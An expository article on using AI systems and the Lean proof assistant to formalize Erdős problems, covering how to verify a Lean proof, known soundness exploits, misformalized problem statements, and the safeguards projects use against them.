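The first paper was about the irrationality of certain infinite sums, including the one in Problem 1051. Aristotle worked for 40 hours over seven turns and produced 751 lines of Lean, with two `sorry`s left. These stood in for a difficult estimate and a nested-interval construction, which Aristotle's report described as the paper's deepest content. The other paper included a proof of Problem 1196, on sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. After four runs and 24 hours, Aristotle returned a 24-line file whose only theorem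 had `sorry` in place of a proof.

LeanMarathon proved all the target theorems from the same inputs, in 8,513 lines for the first paper and 3,988 for Problem 1196. At standard prices, the language model would have cost about $257 and $189 respectively.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Zhang and colleagues had developed LeanMarathon partly on the first paper. After an earlier version spent about twelve days on that paper without proving any of the main theorems, they redesigned the system. Aristotle didn't get a similar chance to be improved. LeanMarathon also found a gap in the published proof of the estimate that Aristotle couldn't prove. The gap may have contributed to Aristotle's failure, since a formalizer that follows the text closely will get stuck where the text is wrong.

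Still, the results show that Problem 728 was a very favourable case. Sothanaphan's write-up of that proof has fourteen lemmas and relies mainly on Kummer's theorem, which was already in Mathlib. LeanMarathon needed 111 lemmas and theorems for the first paper. For Problem 1196, it had to build a chain of results in analysis and probability that Mathlib lacked and that the paper had compressed into a sentence. Aristotle's report on Problem 1196 identified the same gap and suggested that such a formalization usually takes a dedicated team.

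Math Inc.'s AI system Gauss had already formalized Problem 1196 from the second paper in about 4,000 lines, and Alexeev had used OpenAI's Codex for another of the paper's results. Aristotle's failures were easy to recognize because it left a `sorry` at each point it couldn't prove.

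## Running the check and reading what it certifies

Anyone with a computer can repeat the check of Alexeev's file without knowing any number theory. Lean's official guide to validating a proof describes a series of checks, from quick to thorough. How far to go depends on whether the proof might have been written to mislead, and the guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Aristotle wrote `Erdos728b.lean`, so a careful reader should go beyond the quickest check.

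### Repeating the check

The file is in Alexeev's public collection of Lean proofs, in a folder named after Lean version 4.24.0. Lean and Mathlib change quickly, and a proof written for one release often fails to compile in a later one. Monticone (2026), in *How I use Aristotle*, mentions that Aristotle still ran on 4.24.0 in February, when Monticone's own project had already reached a test release of 4.28.0. Opening the file in the newest Lean might therefore produce errors unrelated to the mathematics.

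A basic check has five steps:

1. Download the collection and install the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the file needs.
2. Run `lake exe cache get` to fetch a compiled copy of Mathlib.
3. Compile the file with `lake build` and confirm that there are no errors or warnings.
4. Search the file for the word `sorry`.
5. Add the line `#print axioms erdos_728_fc` after the final theorem and compile again.

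For a complete proof that uses only ordinary mathematics, the last step should print something like this:

```
'erdos_728_fc' depends on axioms:
  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Sothanaphan's write-up doesn't give the list for `Erdos728b.lean`, so readers have to run the command themselves.

The fifth step finds problems that the fourth can miss. Lean treats every unfinished proof as depending on an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command reports this axiom even if the gap is in another file. In April 2025, Lean users noticed that some published proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. The proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that let a failed search command insert a `sorry` without a warning, but listing the axioms would have exposed them.

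The command also needs to name the main theorem. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes an attempt at an Olympiad problem in which Aristotle proved four helper lemmas but not the theorem itself, so checking only the lemmas' axioms would have revealed no problem.

### What the kernel does

Commands such as `decide` are small programs, called tactics, that build a proof. They produce a long formal expression, and the kernel checks that this expression proves the stated theorem.

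In this expression, a theorem with conditions works like a function. Kummer's theorem, for example, requires p to be prime, so its arguments include p and a proof that p is prime, and the kernel checks both. If a tactic applied the theorem to p = 9, it would need a proof that 9 is prime, and the kernel would reject whatever it supplied.

So it doesn't matter much whether the tactics have bugs, or whether Aristotle chose its steps for good reasons. A mistake in either normally leads to an expression that the kernel rejects.

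### The three standard axioms

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's guide treats three of them as harmless:

- `propext` says that two statements are equal if each implies the other, so a proof can replace one with the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal. Mathlib uses this to build the real numbers, where many different sequences of fractions represent the same number.
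- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection that isn't empty, without saying how. In Lean, the rule that every statement is either true or false follows from it and the other two.

Most mathematicians use these principles without mentioning them. The statement of Problem 728 involves real numbers and logarithms, so one would expect all three in its list.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. Someone could declare as an axiom that a good m always exists and derive the rest of the 728 theorem from it in a few lines. Lean would accept the result, but the new axiom would appear in the list. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

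### Calculations in compiled code

The kernel is slow at large calculations. A tactic called `native_decide` avoids this by running the calculation as compiled code and adding an axiom that the answer is right. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the danger. The security company found a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. For a request for one byte at a very distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The company used this mismatch to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it could then prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor displayed the check marks that normally indicate a finished proof.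 However, the list of axioms had an extra entry with `native_decide` in its name.

The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, including the one used for the 728 file. In version 4.24.0 the extra entries have different names, which Axiom Math's *verify proof* lists as `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.ofReduceNat`.

This is worth checking for an Aristotle proof from January 2026. Harmonic's Olympiad proofs had used `native_decide`, and a Lean expert, Kim Morrison, had to check those uses by hand before concluding that they were fine. Alexeev wrote in the discussion Rute started that he had "unknowingly" posted proofs containing it. The argument for Problem 728 doesn't seem to need any large calculation, so an extra axiom of this kind would be surprising but probably easy to remove.

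### Misleading statements

The list of axioms doesn't show whether a theorem means what it appears to mean. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a file could redefine a familiar symbol before stating its theorem.

If a file redefined the sign ∣ as "is at most", the theorem for Problem 728 would look the same, but a = b = 4 and n = 6 would satisfy the divisibility condition, because 576 is at most 1440. Solutions would be easy to find for every window, and the proof would need no unusual axioms.

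An assumption near the top of a file can also become part of a later theorem. If the assumption is impossible, such as 0 = 1, the theorem is worthless. A reader should therefore look at everything in the file that could affect the final statement, including notation, definitions and assumptions. The lemmas and their proofs don't need this scrutiny, because the kernel checks them.

### Independent checkers and the comparator

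A program inside a Lean file can interfere with the check more directly. One debugging option even makes Lean skip the kernel, and a false theorem accepted this way has a clean list of axioms. To catch this, Lean's guide recommends `lean4checker`, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again.

The most thorough check in the guide uses a program called comparator. The reader writes the theorem in a trusted file, with `sorry` as its proof, and gives comparator this file and the proposed solution. For Problem 728, the settings could be:

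```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["erdos_728_fc"],
  "permitted_axioms":
    ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what they can do to the rest of the computer. It then compares the two statements, including every definition they use, so it would reject a solution that redefined ∣. Finally, it checks the axioms and passes the whole solution to the kernel again.

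Comparator needs human help if the trusted file leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. If a challenge asks for a proof of "the conjecture is true if and only if X" and lets the solver choose X, the solver can choose the conjecture itself, which makes the claim obviously true without settling the conjecture. Entries in Formal Conjectures that begin with `answer(sorry)` have this form, but the entry for Problem 728 begins with `True`, so a solver has nothing to choose.

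Lean's evaluation site, lean-eval, uses comparator to judge solutions to hard formalization problems. Submitters write their proofs in separate files and aren't supposed to edit the file that contains the statement.

The last line of the settings turns on nanoda, a second kernel written in Rust by other people. A presentation by Lean (2026) also lists lean4lean, written in Lean, and nanobruijn, written in Rust. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug.

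Such bugs are rare, but the developers fixed two in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and comparator was already immune to it. The other was more serious because a malicious program could use it to prove anything, even when the reader ran comparator, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

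Version 4.24.0 came out before these fixes, but this is little reason to doubt the 728 proof. Both bugs require a program that deliberately attacks the kernel, and Sothanaphan's list of the file's main parts contains only lemmas and theorems. Readers who are still worried can run an up-to-date copy of nanoda on the proof. People can also check the English proofs that now exist, without using Lean.

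### What a successful check establishes

If the file passes, the theorem `erdos_728_fc` follows from the listed axioms by Lean's rules of logic. In short, the theorem is that for every sufficiently small ε > 0, every window contains a solution with a and b greater than εn. This conclusion depends on the checking software being correct, but not on who or what wrote the proof.

Several claims that people make about Problem 728 need other evidence:

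| Claim | Does the check cover it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The formal theorem is true | Yes | The Lean proof |
| GPT-5.2 Pro's English proof is correct | No | Aristotle formalized it, with repairs |
| The theorem is what Erdős meant to ask | No | The 1975 paper and the forum's discussion |
| The English write-up is correct | No | Sothanaphan's check by hand |
| Much larger gaps are possible | No | Proofs by Pomerance and Sothanaphan |
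| Problems 729 and 401 have solutions | No | Separate proofs |
| Nobody had solved the problem before | No | Literature searches |

Alexeev thought that when nobody is trying to cheat, the biggest risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. The formal statement of Problem 728 is short enough for people to examine directly.

### How reliable the English write-up is

Lean checked `Erdos728b.lean`, but not the English text that Sothanaphan derived from it. Sothanaphan has said that he did not know Lean and relied partly on ChatGPT to match his lemmas with the file. An error in that matching would mislead someone studying the Lean code, but it would not invalidate either proof.

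He was in a better position to check the mathematics. The argument is short and uses standard tools, and he went through all of it by hand. He also published his conversations with ChatGPT, so readers can see how the text developed.

The mistakes found so far are minor. Besides the missing bounds in the early version and the misused word "exactly", two slips remain in the version of 27 January. The introduction still says that Theorem 1 "only records the size of k", although the theorem now also bounds a and b. The write-up also describes Erdős's 1968 condition, that a!·b! divides n! alone, as "the case k = 0". That condition omits the factor k! but does not set k to 0, since k is the gap and the 1968 problem was about how large the gap could be.

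In January, Tao suggested that AI tools could produce many versions of a write-up for different readers, with proof assistants to verify the arguments. For Problem 728, AI tools have produced the versions, but proof assistants have not verified them. To verify Sothanaphan's text, someone would have to translate it back into Lean, and repeat this after any substantial revision.

### Larger gaps and Pomerance's note

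The Lean theorem provides a solution for every constant C, so the gap divided by log n can be arbitrarily large. But the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be for a given C, so it doesn't imply, for example, that the gap can be (log n)².

The method does prove this, as Tao observed. The union bound over the primes up to 2k still works if log k is well below μ/8. Since μ is at least about 0.3·log M/log(2k), this holds when (log k)² is less than some small multiple of log M. So k can grow as fast as exp(c√(log M)) for a small constant c, provided the proof makes a larger allowance for spikes.

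Pomerance (2026) worked out the constant in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, proving that for almost all m, C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)). When m is about 10²⁵⁰⁰, this bound is about 2×10²⁶, while a gap of 100.5 log m is about 580,000.

Choosing k = ⌊c log m⌋ in this theorem gives solutions to Problem 728 for any window. Pomerance's note therefore contains a human-written proof of a stronger result than the one in `Erdos728b.lean`. Aristotle has also formalized Pomerance's result, but separately, so checking Alexeev's file doesn't verify it.

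The note also proves that, for almost all m, the stricter condition without k! holds up to about 0.72 log m, the limit that comes from counting factors of 2.

In the theorem about larger gaps, 0.8 can be replaced by any number below √(log 2), or about 0.83. A rough estimate explains this limit. If p is a prime a little larger than k, then m has about log m/log k digits in base p, and each has roughly an even chance of being less than p/2. If all of them are, doubling m produces no carries, and the divisibility can fail at p. There are about a small constant times k/log k primes of this size, so we expect at least one failure once k/log k is much bigger than 2^(log m/log k). Dividing by log k makes little difference when k is this large, so the threshold is roughly where log k equals √(log 2·log m).

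Sothanaphan gives this estimate but doesn't claim it as a proof. He also obtains the same constants as Pomerance in an appendix that ChatGPT drafted and he edited and checked. The improvement comes from counting all carries, instead of only those that large digits force. In base 3, the digit 2 always carries, 0 never does, and 1 carries only if it receives a carry. If x is the long-run proportion of columns that carry, then x = 1/3 + x/3, so x = 1/2. The Lean file counts only the digit 2, which gives 1/3.

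Pomerance adds that if the divisibility holds for almost all m, k must eventually be smaller than any fixed power of m. His argument contains a small slip. He takes an m whose base-p digits are all less than p/2, so that p doesn't divide C(2m, m), and sets k = p. The product (m+1)…(m+p) is then divisible by p, but so is p!, and the two factors cancel in C(m+p, p). The argument works if k = p−1 and the last digit of m is at least 1. For example, when p = 5 and m = 11 (21 in base 5), C(16, 5) = 4368 isn't divisible by 5, but C(15, 4) = 1365 is.

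### Problems 729 and 401

Problem 729 is the question of whether, for every c, there are infinitely many triples with a gap above c log n for which the denominator of n!/(a!·b!) contains only primes below some fixed bound.

The theorem for Problem 728 is too weak to settle Problem 729, which requires the prime factors of the denominator of n!/(a!·b!) to stay below a bound that doesn't grow with n. If a!·b! divides n!·k!, then that denominator divides k!, so its prime factors are at most k, but k grows with n.

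Sothanaphan closes this gap by showing that, for almost all m and every prime p up to 2k, the exponent of p in C(2m, m) exceeds its exponent in C(m+k, k) by at least c₂·log m/log p, where c₂ is a positive constant. Removing k! takes away at most k/(p−1) factors of p, which is about c·log m/(p−1). For large p, this loss is smaller than the surplus because p−1 grows faster than log p. Only primes below a bound that depends only on c can therefore remain in the denominator.

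With the best value of c₂, nearly 1/2, a prime causes no trouble if (p−1)/log p is greater than 2c. For a gap of 100 log m, only primes below about 1,460 can cause trouble.

Problem 401 is a more precise version of the same question. It also limits how many more factors of each small prime a!·b! can have than n!. In the symmetric family, the limit is 2m and the excess is at most a constant multiple of log m, so the examples for Problem 729 work here too.

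The solutions to both problems are separate theorems, and someone who wants Lean's assurance for either has to check a separate formal proof.

### Whether the result was new

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new, so people who know the literature have to judge novelty. KoishiChan's search found no earlier solution to Problem 728, and Tao added some references, but Sothanaphan acknowledges that nobody can rule out an earlier solution.

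The closest known work is Pomerance's 2015 paper, *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. It proves that for any fixed k ≥ 1, m+k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. The proof also uses Kummer's theorem and the fact that the digits of a typical number look random.

This doesn't solve Problem 728, because k stays fixed while m grows. The January proof lets k grow with log m and replaces the single factor m+k with the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k). That replacement depends on the interval bound.

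These steps were probably not difficult for an expert. When Pomerance told the forum how he would adapt his earlier argument, he proposed a lemma identical to the interval bound. But he had an easier starting point, because the problem was clearly stated and he knew it had a solution.

On 5 March 2026, Tao added a note to his January posts saying that the AI methods were "very similar" to those in Pomerance's earlier paper. He still credited the AI solution as the first to address Problem 728 explicitly, but noted that this was partly because the original question was so badly formulated.

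## How other formal statements of Erdős problems went wrong

Problem 728 is one of many Erdős problems with flawed wording, and people can introduce further errors when they translate a problem into Lean. Alexeev distinguishes three kinds of misformalization: a mistake in the code, a missing hypothesis, and a problem that its author had restated badly. In each case, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

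### Slips and missing hypotheses

Alexeev's example of a slip is Problem 480. It concerns an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1, and the question is whether there must be infinitely many pairs m, n with

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5·n).

The right-hand side only makes sense if n ≠ 0, but the Lean statement required m ≠ 0 instead. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so for n = 0 the inequality becomes |xₘ − xₘ| ≤ 0, which is always true. Every positive m then gives a pair, and the theorem follows without any information about the sequence.

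Problem 56 is an example of a missing hypothesis. It is about sets of whole numbers from 1 to N that don't contain k+1 numbers of which no two share a factor. The multiples of the first k primes in this range form such a set, and Erdős conjectured that no such set is larger. The conjecture is trivially false without the hypothesis that N is at least the k-th prime. If k = 3 and N = 4, the first three primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their multiples up to 4 are 2, 3 and 4. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} is larger and still qualifies, because 2 and 4 share a factor.

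Mathematicians had already proved the intended version of Problem 480 and disproved the intended version of Problem 56. The faulty statements have the same answers, so comparing the answers with the literature would not have exposed either error. To find the errors, someone had to look at how the proofs worked or reread the statements.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* similarly classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed. Of these, 252 were mistranslations of clear English statements, 23 came from conventions that the English text left unstated, and 16 came from errors in the English text itself.

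Many translation errors involve details that a mathematician would not normally think about. One definition was meant to describe polynomials with only odd coefficients, but it required the coefficient of *every* power of x to be odd. In Lean, the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. In Problem 944, which is about whether certain graphs exist, the code fixed the set of vertices before it introduced the graph, so a solver could not choose how many vertices to use. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) lists this kind of misplaced variable as a separate type of error. Its main example comes from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, so even very careful projects make this mistake.

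Google DeepMind's team classifies only one of the 291 errors, Problem 728, as a mathematical error in the original question. The earlier Lean entry closely followed the defective wording. For every ε > 0 and C > 0, it required a solution with a gap above C log n but set no upper limit on the gap. Without that limit, n = 1 works for every C: take any whole number a above ε and let b = a+1. The divisibility condition becomes a!·(a+1)! ∣ (2a)!, which always holds because the quotient is a Catalan number, and Catalan numbers are whole. For a = 3, the quotient is 720/144 = 5.

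### Problem 124

Alexeev's example of a badly restated problem is Problem 124, which he solved with Aristotle in November 2025. For whole numbers d and k, let P(d, k) be the set of sums of distinct powers of d in which every exponent is at least k. For example, P(3, 0) contains 1, 3, 4 and 9, but P(3, 1) doesn't contain 1 or 4, because 1 is 3⁰. Now take different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, with

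1/(d₁−1) + … + 1/(dᵣ−1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum with at most one term from each P(dᵢ, k).

Aristotle proved that the answer is yes when k = 0, and the proof is short. If x is any power of one of the dᵢ, then by the formula for a geometric series, the powers of each dᵢ below x add up to at least (x−1)/(dᵢ−1). Over all the dᵢ, these amounts total at least x−1. Each power is therefore at most 1 more than the total of the smaller ones, so adding the powers in order of size never leaves a gap in the sums. With 3, 4 and 7, the three 1s give every total up to 3. Including the power 3 extends this to 6, including 4 extends it to 10, and so on.

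The problem is much harder when k is at least 1, because the 1s are no longer available. The dᵢ also can't all share a common factor. If they were all even, for example, every sum would be even. Stefan Burr, Erdős, Graham and Wen-Ching Li conjectured in 1996 that the answer is still yes for every k when the dᵢ have no common factor, and they proved it for 3, 4 and 7.

Members of the Lean community discussed the news on 30 November in a thread, Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wanted confirmation "before everyone goes crazy" that the formal statement expressed Erdős's idea and that nobody had already solved the problem. He also pointed out that the proof was very short, which he thought unlikely for most interesting problems.

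Bloom replied within three hours. He confirmed that Aristotle had solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source, but said it was the easier of two versions and that the proof didn't appear to apply to the harder one. Erdős had posed the easy version alone, in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the 1996 conjecture and written it down wrongly. But the easy argument doesn't appear in the 1996 paper, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

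Erdős probably meant the harder version. According to the revised entry on the website, which *Open-access mathematical research insights* reproduces, it is unclear whether he intended k = 0 or k = 1 in 1997, and he didn't mention common factors. The answer is yes for k = 0, by the argument above, and no for k = 1 without a condition on common factors, because one can choose only even numbers, such as 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Both literal readings are therefore easy, and the problem is difficult only with the condition from the 1996 paper.

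The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis weakens a theorem, so this could have undermined the result, but Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis.

The revised entry lists the two questions separately and credits Aristotle and Alexeev with solving the easy one. The reproduced copy contains another error. Every term of the sum has dᵣ, the largest number, in place of dᵢ, so the condition becomes r/(dᵣ−1) ≥ 1. This is impossible, because r is at most dᵣ−2, the number of whole numbers from 3 to dᵣ. Anyone who translated this version literally into Lean would get a theorem that is trivially true because no numbers satisfy its condition.

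### Fifty correct answers that missed the point

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in English and checks them itself, and 212 of its answers looked potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians who graded these answers set aside 12 as ambiguous and found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had intended.

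So 50 of the 200 graded answers were correct but missed the intended meaning. They made up 79% of the correct answers. Some of these problems had subtle errors in their wording, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia had picked a legitimate but different meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the website's definitions. "Convolution", for instance, can mean additive or Dirichlet convolution.

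Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification can't help with such difficulties. This seems slightly too strong, since a Lean statement would have fixed the meaning of "convolution" before Aletheia started work. But whoever wrote that statement would still have had to choose the right meaning.

Their Appendix A describes a case that was much harder to detect. Problem 75 is about infinite graphs, which are infinite networks of points joined by edges. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always differ. The question was whether some graph has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, and yet for every ε > 0, once n is large enough, any n of its points include more than n^(1−ε) points with no edges between them.

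Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. It gives a graph with this chromatic number in which any n points can be coloured with at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. The most common colour then covers at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) of the points, which is more than n^(1−ε) for large n. No two points of that colour are joined.

The proof was correct, but outside experts told the team that the problem was missing the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left the condition out, although he included it in two other papers. Another Google model had solved a stronger version of the question, but the graph in its solution has more than ℵ₁ points, so it doesn't meet the missing condition either. Both solutions use substantial theorems about infinite sets, so a reader looking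 only for trivial tricks would not have suspected that the question was misstated.

### What AlphaProof Nexus exposed

In the discussion of Problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested testing an AI system on everything in Formal Conjectures and reporting the successes, failures and faulty statements. Google DeepMind later did something similar with AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that writes proofs directly in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the collection. It resolved nine, and after each success, experts on the team checked the formal statement against the original problem.

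The runs exposed an ambiguity in the word "density" in Problems 125 and 741(i). The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the proportion of numbers up to N that belong to it. For some sets, this proportion keeps rising and falling and has no limit, but one can still use the lower or upper density, which are the lowest and highest values that the proportion keeps approaching. AlphaProof Nexus first found proofs for natural density. After the wording was changed to lower density in Problem 125 and upper density in Problem 741(i), the agent solved both again.

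The answer to Problem 741(i) depends on which kind of density is used. The question is whether every set A for which the sums of two members have positive density can be split into two parts that each have the same property. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that AlphaProof Nexus disproved this for natural density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remained open.

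The nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four unambiguously resolved. For Problem 138, the agent proved a variant, and for Problem 12 it settled two of the three parts. The formal statements in these cases were not necessarily wrong, but describing the results as "nine Erdős problems solved" is misleading.

A misunderstanding about a problem from a list by Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, was easier to resolve because Green could explain what he meant. AlphaProof Nexus solved the problem for real-valued functions, and Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent settled that version too, using a candidate counterexample from numerical experiments. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant in Problems 75, 124 or 728.

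### Safeguards

People now use several safeguards against faulty statements. The table shows what each is good for and whether Problem 728 had it.

| Safeguard | Good at catching | Tends to miss | Problem 728 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of the Lean code | Omitted conditions, wrong quantifiers | Odd cases such as n = 0 | Yes, but an earlier faulty version also got into the collection |
| Attempts to prove and refute the statement | Statements with an easy proof or disproof | Wrong statements that are also hard | Yes, and AlphaProof found a trivial family |
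| Test lemmas about definitions | Faulty definitions | Faulty theorems about sound definitions | Little to test, since the statement uses Mathlib's definitions |
| Suspicion of very short proofs | Trivial readings | Unintended readings that take work | Of little use against the proof of 4 January |
| An expert's choice of question | Ambiguous or badly restated problems | Slips in the code | Partly, through the forum's discussion |
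| A statement fixed before the proof | Statements adjusted to suit a proof | Errors already in the statement | No |

Review is necessary but doesn't catch every error. Google DeepMind's team audited 100 statements from Formal Conjectures and found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could have let a solver claim too much.

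*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error rate in statements written with unusual care. The team, which includes Buzzard, spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand and reviewed every one. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, partly by searching for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. One theorem failed when a quantity was 1, because log 1 = 0.

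Browning and colleagues fixed these errors before releasing the statements, and by October nobody had found another. Their experience suggests AI audits catch many errors that human reviewers miss, at least when people check the models' findings. They count 511 merged fixes in Formal Conjectures by 2 October 2026, more than the 291 that Google DeepMind's team classified, presumably because the two teams counted differently.

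Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and it mostly finds misformalizations. These attempts also help correct the English statements of the problems. For Problem 918, Erdős asked in one paper about a graph in which certain infinite parts have chromatic number *exactly* ℵ₀, the smallest infinity, and in another paper about one in which they have chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀. AlphaProof found that the "exactly" version had a trivial solution. But a failed attempt to prove or disprove a formal statement is only weak evidence that it is right, since a wrong statement can be as hard to prove as the intended one, as happened with Problem 75.

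Tsoukalas and colleagues used test lemmas to check formal definitions of sequences from the OEIS, an encyclopedia of number sequences. Gemini translated 492 open conjectures into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. The team still reviewed the results by hand, because a conjecture can be misstated even if its sequence is defined correctly.

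Buzzard's suspicion of short proofs is a useful rule of thumb. It would have flagged Problems 56, 124 and 480, but some open problems are easy and have attracted little effort. James Hanson, another participant in the discussion of Problem 124, objected to Buzzard's more general argument. Results in logic show that some theorems have only very long proofs, but those theorems may be artificial, and nobody can rule out a three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A short proof is therefore a reason to reread the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is wrong. Proof length would not have helped with Barreto's first proof of Problem 728, which was a real argument for a version of the problem that was too easy.

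FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI released in September 2026, relies more on expert judgment. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the open problems on his website. Where a problem contained several possible questions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures. AI produced the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

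This protects well against a repeat of Problem 124, since the person who knows the problems best decides what each one means, but less well against a slip like the one in Problem 480. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that the 18 new statements might contain errors, and said it was looking for more reviewers. The statements matter more as people solve the problems, and by 29 October 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

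FrontierMath Erdős and Formal Conjectures also publish statements before anyone has a proof, so solvers can't adjust a statement to fit their proof. This has helped with some of the year's biggest results. After Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomial maps, people confirmed it with a Lean proof of a statement already in Formal Conjectures. OpenAI also used the collection's statement, with only technical changes, for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Problem 728 didn't have this protection, because people corrected the question while the AI systems were solving it.

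OpenAI published results on 372 more open problems on 6 October 2026 and announced Lean formalizations for many of them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Four days later, in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For one major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, they thought there was little room for error because the statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.
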